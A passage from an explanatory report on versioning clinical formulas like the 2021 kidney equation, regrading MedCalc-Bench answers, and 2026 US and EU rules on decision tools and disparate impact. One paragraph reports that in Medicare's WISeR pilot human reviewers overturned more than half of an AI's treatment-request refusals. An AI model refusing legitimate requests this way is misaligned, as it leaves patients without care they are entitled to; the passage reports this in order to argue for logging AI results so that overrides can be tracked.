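| Owner | Head of the hospital laboratory |
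| Users | Transplant clinic, pharmacy, kidney-failure model |
| Next review | June 2027, or when the creatinine test changes |

The test case takes one line and can catch serious mistakes. It would have exposed the faulty constant in MedCalc-Bench, whose code gave 14.1 for this man.

American hospitals have been able to get much of this information from their software suppliers. Since January 2025, certified health-record software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, its data, validation and known risks, and the plan for monitoring it. The federal health IT office is now withdrawing the requirement, partly because doctors rarely opened these descriptions during care. Nonalgorithmic replies that the main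 readers were hospitals' purchasing and safety teams. It advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts and ask for them again with every update.

A hospital should also log the software's result separately from the final decision, because final decisions alone don't show how often reviewers overrule the software. Medicare's WISeR pilot, for example, uses AI to review requests for treatment. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after human review, so reviewers overturned more than half of the AI's refusals.

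### Passing a new version on

The list of users in the version record matters most when the formula changes. A model that has learned to compensate for an old index can become less accurate when its input improves. A safe change takes several steps:

1. Give the new version its own column, such as "egfr_2021", and never overwrite the old one.
2. Recalculate past values if the inputs survive, and mark the date of the break if they don't.
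3. Run both versions side by side and send each user a count of the people who cross its cutoffs.
4. Have each team retrain or recalibrate its model on the new column and test it against real outcomes before switching.
5. Set a date on which the old column stops updating, and keep its past values for audits and compensation.

Without the last step, teams may rely on the old column indefinitely. The order matters too, because a model that uses another model's forecast as an input has to come after that forecast has settled.

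Benchmarks need version numbers for the same reason. Of the 1,100 questions in MedCalc-Bench, 80 are on the four formulas that have been replaced. Suppose a model gets 72 of those 80 right under the old answer key and 8 under a corrected one. Its total score falls by 64/1,100, or 5.8 percentage points, though the model hasn't changed. The benchmark's owner should regrade stored answers with both keys and publish both scores. The owner should also state in each question whether to use a named formula or give the best current estimate, since the answers can differ.

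When a language model has learned a coefficient from text, its developer can't correct it by replacing a column of data. The developer can give the model a calculator with the new formula, but should also test the model's answers when it doesn't use the calculator.

### Legal duties in December 2026

Several of the laws that might force a repair have become weaker since 2025.

| Law | Position in early December 2026 |
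|---|---|
| Section 1557, US health care | Duty on decision tools in force |
| US transparency rule for health-record software | In force until 28 December 2026 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The regulation no longer recognises disparate impact, and lawsuits are challenging the change |
| EU AI Act, data requirements | Due in August 2026 for many uses, with a later date proposed |

Section 1557 requires health providers that receive federal money to look for discrimination in decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input. The duty covers more than race terms, so it applies to the 2021 kidney equation, which uses age and sex. In Tennessee v. Kennedy, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule on 22 October 2025, but those parts concerned gender identity. The health department announced on 1 June that the core protections remain in effect (HHS, 2026), so the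 duty on decision tools appears to stand.

A new rule under Title VI, the civil rights law on which Section 1557 relies for its ban on race discrimination, may narrow that ban. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers the rule, which removes disparate impact as a basis for finding discrimination. Disparate impact means that a neutral policy harms one group more than others without good reason. Challenges to a race-free formula that works badly for one group usually depend on this theory, while challenges to a formula with a race term don't, because such a formula explicitly treats patients differently by race.

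The transparency rule will end within weeks. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the new regulation removes both the source attributes and the developers' duty to manage their tools' risks. After that, a hospital can get the information only if its supplier agrees to provide it.

In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has removed the "effects test", its version of disparate impact, from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The test had been there since 1977 (National Consumer Law Center, 2026). The change took effect on 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). By then the bureau had stopped using disparate impact in its own enforcement (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission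 stopped doing so in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

This matters for credit scores because they don't use race, so a score that is noisier for minority applicants was open to challenge mainly through the effects test. Lenders still can't use the most direct repair, a separate formula for each racial group, because the law forbids treating applicants differently by race.

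The effects test could return. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the law. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit to overturn the change (Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Mortgage lenders also have to follow the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that this law allows disparate-impact claims, and the CFPB's regulation can't change that.

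The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring the checks an old index needs. Its Article 10 covers high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Their training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting where the system will operate, and providers must look for biases. A calculator that only applies a fixed formula probably isn't an AI system under the Act, but a model trained on the calculator's results is.

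The Act originally applied these requirements to credit scoring from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A developer needs to check the Act's current consolidated text for the date that applies.
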